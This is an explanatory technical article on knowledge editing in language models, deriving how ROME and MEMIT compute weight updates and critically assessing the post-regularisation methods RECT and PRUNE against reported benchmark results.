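# Post-regularisation in knowledge editing: RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and behaviour on unrelated inputs

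## How a fact is edited, and where a later constraint enters

Knowledge editing techniques change what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining it. A model learns facts from text and stores them in its weights, the large matrices of numbers that turn an input into an output. A fact that was wrong in the training text, or has since gone out of date, stays in the weights until someone changes them. Retraining does this but is very expensive, so an editing method instead computes a change to a few of the matrices and adds it, leaving the rest of the model as it was.

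The weights changed to edit a fact are also used for many other facts and for the model's other abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic. An edit can therefore change answers to unrelated questions, and a long series of edits can ruin the model. One response is post-regularisation, which takes the weight change computed by an existing method and removes part of it, shrinks it or rebuilds it before keeping it. RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit, all from 2024 and 2025, work this way. The existing method's calculation already includes a safeguard for unrelated knowledge, so judging what these three add requires knowing how that calculation works.

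### A layer as a store of keys and values

CounterFact is a dataset of deliberately false facts for testing editors. Its first record, which *CollabEdit* (2024) prints in its appendix, is about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Her mother tongue is French, and the edit should make the model answer "English".

Language models of this kind are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part has two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, and the second, W, returns it to its original width. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, the narrow vector has 1,600 entries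 and the wide one 6,400, so each layer's W has about ten million entries.

W takes in a wide vector k and outputs v = Wk. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the feed-forward part as a memory in which each hidden unit is a cell with its own key and value. The editing methods below rest on a different view, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They treat W as a single linear memory for a whole collection of keys K and values V, with WK ≈ V in the least-squares sense, so no one cell contains Darrieux's mother tongue. At the end of her name, the model forms a key k that stands for her, and later layers can extract from Wk that she is an actress, that she speaks French, and so on.

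An edit replaces W with W + Δ, where the update Δ should make Darrieux's key produce a vector that leads to "English". But every other key is now multiplied by W + Δ too. For example, the mother tongue of Léon Blum, the French prime minister, was also French. If his key is k′, the layer used to return Wk′ and now returns Wk′ + Δk′, so the edit's side effect on Blum at this layer is exactly Δk′.

### ROME: one fact in one layer

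ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which pick the layers thought to hold a fact and calculate a change to their weights. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by an experiment called causal tracing. They run a prompt through the model and record every intermediate vector, then run it again with random noise on the tokens of the subject's name. They then repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut that probability from an average of 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. At that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward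 layer in the middle of the model and takes its key from the last token of the subject's name.

The key comes straight from the model. ROME feeds it the name after 50 short random openings, reads off the wide vector at the last token each time, and averages. Nothing in these texts need mention languages, so the key k* stands for Darrieux and not for the question about her. (Later papers are often looser here. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, describe the key as encoding subject and relation together.)

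ROME finds the new value by treating the layer's output at that token as a free vector and adjusting it by gradient descent until the rest of the model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so the new vector is meant to change her language and little else about her. The model's weights stay fixed during this search, which only produces a target, v*.

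What remains is a least-squares problem. Among all matrices that send k* exactly to v*, ROME takes the one that fits the old keys and values with the smallest squared error. The answer has a closed form:

Δ = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), with C = KKᵀ

The residual, v* − Wk*, is the difference between the value the edit is meant to produce and the value the layer now produces. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys. Nobody can list the keys that a model learned in training, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. C records how strongly ordinary text activates each entry of the key vector, and which entries it activates together.

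Its role becomes visible when the update meets Blum's key:

Δk′ = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Blum's output moves in the same direction as Darrieux's, by a fraction of the residual that depends on how much the two keys overlap after C⁻¹ reweights them. Suppose keys had only two entries, and ordinary text used the first heavily and the second hardly at all, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* is (1, 1), a key (1, 0), typical of ordinary text, receives about 1% of the residual, and a key (0, 1) receives about 99%. With the identity matrix in place of C, each would receive half, so weighting by C⁻¹ shifts the edit away from the direction that ordinary text uses and towards one that it rarely uses.

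Real keys are also very unevenly spread. The standard way to describe this is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix A as a sum σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …. The q's are perpendicular input directions and the p's are perpendicular output directions, all of length one, and each singular value σ is the factor by which A stretches an input along its q. For a matrix whose columns are keys, the p's are directions in the space of keys, and a large σ marks a direction that the keys use a lot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, computed the singular values for keys from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences at layer 8 of GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B, two larger models with 6 and 8 billion parameters. The top 1% of the singular values made up over 23% of their total. The same values appear squared in C, so the concentration there is even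 sharper. C⁻¹ strongly damps the few directions that the keys use heavily, and an edit can go in the many directions that they hardly use.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact per calculation. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to insert thousands at once by spreading the change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, chosen using causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. In practice, it caps the size of the change at three quarters of the original vector's length. It then updates the layers in order, making a sixth of the needed change at layer 3, a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and so on until it makes the last of the change at layer 8. Each update alters the input to the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes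 the activations after every step.

At each layer the update is the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖²

K1 holds the keys of the facts to edit, one per column, and V1 the values wanted for them. K0 holds the preserved keys, a sample from ordinary text that stands for everything the edit should leave alone, and V0 their present values. The first term is therefore the error on the new facts and the second the damage to the old ones. If W already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, the second term equals ‖ΔK0‖² plus a constant: it penalises precisely the side effect Δk′ from before, squared and summed over the sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ) = (V1 − WK1)K1ᵀ, and hence

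Δ = R K1ᵀ (C + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹

R = V1 − WK1 is the residual, now with one column per fact. The factor K1ᵀ pairs each column of R with its key. K1K1ᵀ accounts for overlap among the new keys, so that two similar subjects in one batch do not each add a full-sized update. C stands in for K0K0ᵀ, and MEMIT computes it as λ times the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, with λ = 15,000 for GPT-J.

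The number λ sets how heavily MEMIT weighs changes to old knowledge against error on the new edit. It would make no difference in ROME, where the scale of C cancels from the formula and the edit is always made in full. For a single MEMIT edit with key k, Liu and colleagues show that the layer's output moves by a fraction E/(1 + E) of the residual, where E = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the two-entry example above, the key (1, 1) has E = 1.01 and gets about half of the change it needs, while a key (1, 0), which lies wholly in the crowded direction, gets 1%. Dividing λ by ten raises the figure for (1, 1) to 91%, but it also disturbs the outputs for old keys more.

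Meng and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied λ on GPT-J. As λ rose, answers about neighbouring subjects held up better and the text stayed more fluent, but fewer of the edits took effect. This is the most direct evidence that C affects the model's behaviour, since nothing else changed between the runs. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, later showed that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve some outputs while memorising others. ROME makes memorising a strict condition, while MEMIT treats it as an error to minimise. When they restricted both methods to one layer and made single edits, the scores were almost identical. RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit therefore add to a calculation that already takes side effects into account.

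### Scoring an edit

Three scores recur in this literature, all illustrated by the Darrieux record. Efficacy measures whether the model, given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", now assigns "English" a higher probability than "French". Generality applies the same test to paraphrases, some of them odd. One puts an irrelevant sentence about two people called Shayna and Yossel before "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Locality measures whether the model still ranks "French" above "English" after "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is". Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, note that efficacy is also called reliability, generality is also called paraphrase, and locality is also called specificity. Their formal definition of locality is stricter than CounterFact's because it requires the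 edited model to return the same output as before on every input that is not similar to the edit.

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts like the Blum example. The other standard dataset is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which consists of questions and answers. In the version Meng and colleagues used for ROME, each record has one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and the test is whether the model's top answer is correct. They warned that the ZsRE locality score is barely sensitive to damage, because the unrelated facts can be about any subject, while an edit's side effects fall mostly on similar subjects.

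Neither dataset measures whether the model can still do other things, so researchers also test its general abilities, meaning its performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RECT, used eight such tasks: school mathematics, natural language inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. As the researchers edited one fact after another with ROME, performance on these tasks fluctuated and drifted downward.

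The way edits are applied matters as much as their number. A single edit changes an unedited model once. A batch edit writes many facts in one calculation, as MEMIT can. In sequential editing, each calculation starts from the model produced by the previous one, whether it adds one fact or a batch. The table gives CounterFact scores for GPT-J under some of these regimes.

| GPT-J on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Source |
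|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME, 10,000 facts one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 2,000 facts in sequence | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | Fang and colleagues |

After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scores near 50 on all three measures, which is chance level, so it has in effect stopped distinguishing the old answer from the new. MEMIT does far better, but it loses about twice as much locality over 2,000 sequential edits as over 10,000 in one batch. The exact ratio is unreliable because the two MEMIT rows come from different papers. The direction is consistent with *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), in which locality fell continuously under both methods over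 up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, made one fact at a time. In that study, the model forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

The formula suggests why a sequence of edits is harder than a single edit. Each calculation penalises only the disturbance that its own Δ adds to the current W. It does not account for how far W has already drifted from the original model, so the small disturbances accumulate. C comes from ordinary text, so it also lacks the keys of earlier edits unless the method adds a history term for them.

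### The second step: from Δ to g(Δ)

Post-regularisation enters after a base editor such as ROME or MEMIT has computed the update Δ. A function g turns Δ into g(Δ), and the edited weights become W + g(Δ) instead of W + Δ. In RECT, g sets to zero the entries of Δ that are small relative to the weights they change. PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update, and AdaEdit rebuilds the update from a few sparse directions. A results table that compares RECT with MEMIT is therefore usually comparing MEMIT with and without one extra operation. Gu and colleagues applied RECT to both ROME and MEMIT without altering either editor.

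The solver uses the keys and target values of the new facts and, through C, a summary of about 100,000 samples of ordinary text. The later regularisation step usually has only Δ and W. Without keys, it cannot compute the side effect Δk′ on any key, so it relies on properties of the matrices themselves, such as the size of their entries or singular values.

Such a property is sometimes a good guide. In the two-entry example, each row of ROME's Δ is proportional to (0.01, 1), and deleting the small entry weakens the edit by 1% while removing the leak onto ordinary text. But if ordinary keys lie close to multiples of (1, 1) and the solver has produced a row (1, −0.9), the two entries nearly cancel on a key such as (1, 1), leaving 0.1. Deleting the −0.9 makes that disturbance ten times as large. Δ alone is not enough to tell which case it came from.

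If C is invertible, Δ is the only minimum of MEMIT's objective at each layer. Gupta and colleagues note that C is invertible in practice, because this takes 6,400 independent keys for GPT-2 XL and the samples are much larger than that. Any g that changes Δ therefore raises the objective's total of the two errors, though it can still lower the preservation error by giving up some of the edit. Halving Δ, for example, cuts ‖ΔK0‖² to a quarter, but a larger λ also lowers this error, and does so with the smallest possible increase in edit error. Post-regularisation can do better than a larger λ only if the objective leaves out something that matters. The sampled keys may represent the model's knowledge poorly, or the damage may come from changes that build up over many edits, which a calculation made one edit at a time does not account for. Gu and colleagues argue for a version of the second explanation,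 in which editing changes the weights too much, the model overfits to the new facts, and the overfitting accumulates.

The alternative is a built-in constraint, a preservation requirement inside the calculation that produces Δ. The C term is a soft constraint of this kind. Fang and colleagues impose a harder one in AlphaEdit by allowing only updates that leave the outputs for K0 (almost) unchanged and solving for the best edit among those. Because the constraint applies from the start, the solver can search within it for another way to reach V1. Post-regularisation applies g after the solving is finished, so if g removes a part of Δ that the answer "English" depended on, no later step restores it.

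## RECT: keeping only the largest relative weight changes

Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, short for "relative change in weight", after finding that editing harms a model's general abilities. They applied four editors to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, using facts from ZsRE, and compared each model's scores on their eight general tasks before and after editing. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used KN, which finds individual neurons tied to a fact and changes their weights directly, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight update.

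A single KN edit brought the scores on every task close to zero. ROME lowered scores more gradually, over runs of 20 edits on GPT-2 XL, 10 on LLaMA-1 and 40 on LLaMA-2. ROME changes only one matrix, which holds about 0.7% of the parameters in GPT-2 XL, so changing a small part of the model is enough to cause these losses. When MEND or MEMIT edited many facts in a single calculation, scores also fell in most cases as the batch grew, with batches of up to 3,000 facts for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

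### How ROME changes the weights

To find out why abilities fall, Gu and colleagues examined how ROME changes the weights of GPT-2 XL. For each entry they calculated δ = |ΔW/W|, the size of the change as a fraction of the original weight (ΔW is their notation for the update Δ). Averaged over 100 single edits, only 20% of the entries changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and 10% by more than 17.1%. They also made edits in sequence and added up the absolute changes over all entries, which gives the Manhattan distance between the old and new matrices.

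| Edits | Manhattan distance | Entries with δ above 0.077 | Entries with δ above 0.171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

After 15 edits, more than half of the ten million entries differ from their original values by over 17.1%, a large change for 15 facts. The distance is about seven times what it was after one edit. If the edits were unrelated and the same size, many of their changes would cancel, and the distance would grow only about fourfold (the square root of 15). So either successive edits tend to push the weights in the same directions, or later updates are larger. Either way, the table supports the claim that the changes build up.

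Gu and colleagues also infer that a single update may be sparse, with a few important entries and many minor ones. The percentages are weak evidence for this. Suppose that nothing was sparse, and that the update and the weights were random numbers from two unrelated bell curves centred on zero. Their ratio would then follow a known distribution, the Cauchy distribution. If 20% of the ratios were above 0.077, 9.2% would be above 0.171, and the figure for ROME is 10%. Many weights are close to zero, and dividing by them produces some very large ratios whatever the update looks like. (AdaEdit starts from a separate finding of sparsity, in MEMIT's updates.)

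### The filter

RECT calculates δ for every entry of the update, keeps the k% of entries with the highest values, and sets the rest to zero:

g(Δ)ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ if δᵢⱼ is in the top k%, and 0 otherwise

The entries that survive keep their full size, and the filter adds little to the cost of an edit.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a 4 × 4 matrix and k = 25, so RECT keeps the changes to four of the 16 weights. It keeps a change of 0.1 to a weight of 1, where δ is 0.1, but deletes a change of 0.09 to a weight of 9, where δ is only 0.01. It also keeps changes of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 to weights of 2, 6 and 8. The four changes it keeps are also the largest in absolute terms, so dividing by W makes no difference in this example. It would make a difference if the weight of 9 were due to change by 0.3, because RECT would still delete that change while keeping the smaller change of 0.1.

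The filter also breaks ROME's guarantee that the edited key k* maps exactly to the target value v*. In GPT-2 XL, each of the 1,600 numbers in the layer's output is a sum of 6,400 products, one for each entry of the key. RECT discards a different set of weight changes for each sum, so some of the 1,600 numbers get closer to their targets than others. The output therefore usually misses v* and no longer moves straight towards it.

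### What Gu and colleagues tested

The experiments covered k = 80, 60, 40 and 20, with ROME and MEMIT on all three models. At 40%, they compared RECT with keeping a random 40% of the update's entries and with compressing the update to 40% using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. RECT did best, keeping over 94% of the efficacy and generality of the unfiltered edits and improving locality. Keeping only 20% of the entries removed too much and hurt editing performance.

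One likely reason an edit can still work after losing 60% of its entries is that the unfiltered edit is much stronger than it needs to be. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured this for EMMET, a version of ROME that can edit facts in batches. On GPT-2 XL, the new answers had an average probability of 0.98 after editing, compared with 0.39 for facts that the model had learned in training. An edit can lose much of that margin and still leave the new answer as the most likely one.

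RECT's win over random selection is weak evidence that δ is a good criterion. Under the same bell-curve assumption as above, the 40% of entries with the highest δ make up about 70% of the update's squared size, while a random 40% make up only 40%. RECT would therefore keep more of the edit than random selection even if the original weights had no bearing on which entries matter. A better test would compare RECT with keeping the 40% of entries that change most in absolute terms, which make up about 87% of the squared size. Gu and colleagues did not run this comparison, so it is unclear whether dividing by W helps or hurts.

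They suggest that locality improved because the deleted entries contained noise from the editing data. But a smaller update usually disturbs other answers less, whether or not the deleted entries were noise. The edits also came from ZsRE, whose locality score barely changes when a model is damaged, as Meng and colleagues had warned.

Gu and colleagues tested how RECT affects general abilities when used with ROME on GPT-2 XL, making up to 20 sequential edits. On most tasks, including summarisation and both kinds of question answering, the model kept more of its abilities as RECT deleted more of each update. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues do not explain why.

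Any method that shrinks the update should show a trend like this, since deleting the whole update would preserve every ability and edit nothing. A better measure is how much ability a method preserves for a given loss of editing performance. A simple way to test this would be to compare RECT with the full update multiplied by a constant below one, or with MEMIT at a higher λ. The results show that RECT reduces the damage from up to 20 ROME edits, but without either comparison they don't establish whether its choice of entries is the reason.

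Twenty edits is also a small number, and Gu and colleagues say they do not know whether RECT works for more. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added RECT and similar methods to a base editor without a history term, and the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits.

### Dividing by the original weight

RECT assumes that an entry with a small relative change contributes little to the edit. In a linear layer, the entry in row i and column j of the update adds Δᵢⱼkⱼ to the i-th number in the output, where kⱼ is the j-th number in the key. The original weight Wᵢⱼ does not appear in this product.

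For example, suppose one weight is 0.0001 and changes by 0.001, while another in the same column is 0.1 and changes by 0.005. Their δ values are 10 and 0.05, so RECT ranks the change to the smaller weight far higher. Yet the change to the larger weight affects the output five times as much for every key.

The ratio can still be a better measure than absolute change. Since |Δᵢⱼ/Wᵢⱼ| equals |Δᵢⱼkⱼ| / |Wᵢⱼkⱼ| whenever kⱼ is not zero, δ is also the fraction by which a weight's own contribution to the output changes. If some entries of the key are always small and have large weights to compensate, ranking by absolute change would overrate changes to those weights, and δ corrects for this without using any keys.

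But the output is a sum of thousands of contributions, and a negligible one may still be negligible after growing tenfold. The size of Δᵢⱼkⱼ is what matters, and it can be estimated from information the base editor already has. The editor has k* for the edited fact, and the diagonal of C shows how large each kⱼ tends to be in ordinary text, but RECT uses neither. Even a filter that used them would still apply to each entry separately, and deleting an entry that was cancelling another can make a side effect worse, as in the (1, −0.9) example above.

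The criterion also fits awkwardly with the diagnosis behind it. RECT keeps the largest relative changes in full and removes the smallest, but if editing does harm by changing the weights too much, one would expect the remedy to start with the largest changes. Under the bell-curve assumption, RECT at 40% deletes more than half of the entries but only about 30% of the update's squared size.

### Is overfitting the cause?

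Gu and colleagues' evidence for blaming overfitting is that the weight changes grow as the abilities decline. The same would happen if large weight changes did harm in some other way, so this does not show that overfitting is the cause.

Overfitting does occur, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They then asked questions that mention Microsoft or founders but have a different answer, and checked the probability the model assigned to "Steve Jobs". The table gives the average probability of the edited answer on GPT-J for three kinds of question.

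| Kind of question | Example | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the new fact and a further one | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
| Same subject, different property | When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Different subject, same property | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% |

These failures are severe, but they mostly concern the edited subject, which is consistent with ROME and MEMIT using a key that represents the subject and not the question about it. Overfitting to the subject is a weaker explanation for the damage that prompted RECT. A conversation to be summarised will rarely mention any of the 20 edited subjects, so a tendency to say "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up cannot explain why summaries get worse. Overfitting could explain this only if it spread well beyond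 the edited subjects as edits accumulated.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether limiting the weight change prevents overfitting, by capping how far any single weight could move during ordinary fine-tuning. A tight cap reduced overfitting, but many edits then failed on paraphrases. When the cap was loose enough for paraphrases to work, overfitting was pronounced again. RECT limits the update differently, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that smaller weight changes are enough to prevent overfitting.

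Changing the training examples had a clearer effect. When Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT additional facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, it overfitted less on all of their tests. Additional paraphrases of the new fact made it overfit more. This suggests that overfitting depends largely on the training examples, which RECT does not change.

Gupta and colleagues reduced the overfitting and checked whether general abilities held up better, which is a stronger test of Gu and colleagues' explanation. They trace the overfitting to the search for the target value v*, which keeps raising the probability of the new answer after it has become the most likely one. They therefore stop the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token in every context the search uses. On LLaMA-3-8B, this lowered the average probability of an edited fact from 0.77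 to 0.41 with MEMIT and from 0.99 to 0.61 with EMMET. The unedited model gave facts it already knew an average probability of 0.49.

Gupta and colleagues then made 10,000 edits in batches of 100. With early stopping, the models kept their general abilities for longer under MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so overfitting does seem to cause part of the damage. But under EMMET, abilities declined about as they had before. EMMET is the closest of these editors to ROME, and it overfitted the most on LLaMA-3-8B, so if overfitting were the main cause, early stopping should have helped it most. Gupta and colleagues also propose a separate cause, which is that the edited matrices grow as edits accumulate, and their outputs increasingly outweigh those of the other layers.

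Early stopping also changes v* before the editor computes the update, whereas RECT deletes entries from an update already computed to match an overfitted v*. Those deletions can make the edit fall short of v*, but they cannot produce a better v*.

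## PRUNE: shrinking the largest singular values of the accumulated update

PRUNE lets a run of edits accumulate, finds the directions in which the total change stretches its inputs the most, and shrinks the change in those directions. This is roughly the reverse of RECT, which deletes the smallest changes and leaves the largest alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed PRUNE in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, in the same year as RECT, and the two teams overlap. The name stands for "Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing", and the upper bound comes from an argument about the condition number of the edited matrix.

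### The argument from the condition number

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, κ = σmax/σmin. Suppose a matrix scales one input direction by 10 and another by 0.5, so that κ = 20. Moving the output by 1 then takes an input change of 0.1 in the first direction and 2 in the second.

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to keys and values. An edit changes the output for an old key k from v to v + Δk, and they ask how far the key would have to shift to bring v back. If the shift is s, then

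(W + Δ)(k + s) = v

Such a shift normally exists because keys have more entries than values. But the layers below still pass on the old key, so the layer returns the wrong value. The size of the required shift therefore measures how badly the edit has mismatched an old key and its value.

A theorem from matrix perturbation theory limits this size. For a matrix like W, with more columns than rows and no singular value equal to zero, the bound simplifies to

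‖s‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂‖E₁‖/‖W‖ + Ψ(κ̂‖E₂‖/‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector or the largest singular value of a matrix. E₁ is the part of Δ that acts on the row space of W, E₂ is the part that acts on its null space (the inputs W maps to zero), and Ψ(x) = x/√(1 + x²). The factor κ̂ is at most κ/γ, where γ = 1 − ‖E₁‖/σmin must be positive. Ma and colleagues conclude that a higher condition number raises the limit on the shift, so an edit can do more damage.

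As the last step of its argument, the PRUNE paper measures how the condition number changes as LLaMA-2 7B is edited one CounterFact fact at a time with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The condition number rose under all three editors, and faster as the edits accumulated. The smallest singular value hardly changed, so the rise came from the largest. To find the source of this increase, the paper adds up the updates and computes the largest singular value of the sum.

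| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the growth to overlap between edits. In their extreme case, repeating the same edit N times makes the largest singular value of the summed update N times that of a single edit.

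Overlap is unlikely to explain the MEMIT figures on its own. The last 100 edits must have added at least 912, an average of over 9 each even if they all pushed in exactly the same direction. The first ten edits together came to 7.46, so the later updates were almost certainly much larger than the early ones. One possible reason is that the model was already breaking down, which would give the editor strange keys and large residuals. In that case, the damage caused some of the growth, rather than the other way round.

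### Gaps in the argument

The most serious problem is that the largest singular value cancels out of the bound. Every κ̂ in the formula is ‖W‖ times the norm of an inverse matrix, and the formula divides it by ‖W‖. For a small update, this leaves roughly the size of the update divided by σmin. In the example above, raising the largest singular value from 10 to 100 would raise the condition number from 20 to 200, but correcting an error of 1 in the weak direction would still take a shift of 2.

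Ma and colleagues measured this pattern, with σmax growing and σmin almost constant. They infer that the 201st edit probably disturbs the model much more than the first, because the condition number is higher by then. The theorem supports this inference only if the 201st update is larger than the first. It may well be, given how fast the sums grew, but then the update's size explains the greater disturbance without the condition number.

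A low condition number doesn't show that old outputs are preserved, either. Suppose W stretches two directions by 10 and 1, and an edit raises the 1 to 10. The condition number falls from 10 to 1, the lowest possible value, but some old outputs become ten times too large. Orthogonal editing, the approach of *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), changes the weights but leaves the condition number unchanged.

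The theorem also covers only the shortest key that produces a given value v, although many keys produce the same value. In GPT-2 XL, W maps 6,400-dimensional keys to 1,600-dimensional values, so it ignores a 4,800-dimensional space of inputs. A real key can have a large component in that space. This component has no effect before the edit, but an update may act on it, and the bound does not account for that.

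Finally, the bound on κ̂ requires ‖E₁‖ to be smaller than W's smallest singular value. Ma and colleagues checked a weaker condition, that some single updates had norms much smaller than W's largest singular value. The requirement is even harder to meet for the accumulated update. PRUNE intervenes only when that update has a singular value above W's largest, and by then γ can be positive only if nearly all of the update acts on inputs that W maps to zero. Liu and colleagues list PRUNE's analysis among those that either cover only single edits or rely on overly idealised assumptions, and they argue that a theory of collapse has to follow the weights through the whole sequence of edits.

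### How PRUNE shrinks the update

PRUNE works on the accumulated update D, which is the edited matrix minus the original W. It computes the singular value decomposition of both W and D, and compares each singular value σ̂ of D with σmax, the largest singular value of W. If σ̂ is no larger than σmax, it stays as it is. Otherwise PRUNE replaces it with

F(σ̂) = log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σmax) + σmax

PRUNE then rebuilds the accumulated update D from the new singular values and the original singular vectors, and adds the result to the original weights W. Ma and colleagues shrink D rather than the edited matrix because shrinking the edited matrix would also damage the original weights.

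To see how strong this is, suppose that σmax is 10 (an invented figure). With α = 1.2, the function reduces 57.61 to 19.6 and 935 to 34.9. With α = e, about 2.718, it reduces them to 11.8 and 14.5. A larger α therefore shrinks more. Ma and colleagues chose α separately for each combination of editor, model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
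| LLaMA-2, CounterFact | 1.2 | e | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 1.5 | e | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, ZsRE | 1.2 | e | e |

If W's largest singular value, σmax, is below 1/ln α (about 5.5 for α = 1.2), the logarithm raises singular values just above σmax instead of shrinking them. With σmax = 2, for example, it turns 4 into 5.8. Ma and colleagues also tried a linear function that halves the excess over σmax. It helped, but clearly less than the logarithm after many edits, which is unsurprising because halving an excess of 900 still leaves 450.

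There is a simpler case for PRUNE than the one from the condition number. The side effect on any key k has squared length

‖Dk‖² = σ̂₁²(q₁ᵀk)² + σ̂₂²(q₂ᵀk)² + …

where the q's are D's input directions. Lowering any σ̂ can only reduce this sum or leave it unchanged. So as long as F does lower the values it changes, PRUNE cannot enlarge the side effect on any key at that layer. RECT offers no such assurance, since it can delete an entry that was cancelling another.

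But the formula doesn't show how much a given key benefits, and the shrinking has no effect on a key perpendicular to all the shrunken directions. The threshold also allows large changes to W. PRUNE would not shrink an update that exactly cancelled W's strongest direction, although that update would leave W with a singular value of zero and an infinite condition number.

Multiplying all of D by a constant below one would also reduce every side effect, but PRUNE leaves the smaller singular values unchanged. Ma and colleagues expect this to preserve the edits, because they think the largest singular values mostly hold redundant information from overfitting. PRUNE differs from uniform scaling only once several edits have accumulated. A single ROME update has just one non-zero singular value, so PRUNE can only rescale the whole edit or leave it unchanged.

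### Results with facts

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. They made edits one at a time and then tested the final model on all of them, which is harder than testing each edit as soon as it is made. They measured general abilities on school mathematics, dialogue summarisation, question answering and natural language inference. In the main experiments they applied PRUNE only once, after the last edit.

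On LLaMA-2 with ZsRE facts, task scores stayed fairly stable for about 50 edits with ROME and MEMIT. By 100 edits, MEMIT had brought them close to zero. With PRUNE, the scores after 100 MEMIT edits stayed near those of the unedited model, and the edits were also preserved much better. Ma and colleagues saw the same trend with ROME.

The MEMIT result is the best evidence for PRUNE. The models with and without PRUNE contain the same 100 updates and differ only in the singular values that PRUNE shrank. So the model's abilities were still in its weights after editing, but a few directions with oversized singular values in the accumulated update were preventing the model from using those abilities.

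To examine why PRUNE recovers earlier edits, Ma and colleagues made 200 ROME edits to LLaMA-2 and looked at the first 100, which the model is more likely to forget. ROME changes a single matrix, so the keys of those facts stay the same and any change in their values comes from that matrix. After all 200 edits, the values were far from those ROME had originally written, but PRUNE brought them close again. The comparison used a two-dimensional projection of the values, so it shows only part of the difference, but it fits the idea that later edits had been masking earlier ones.

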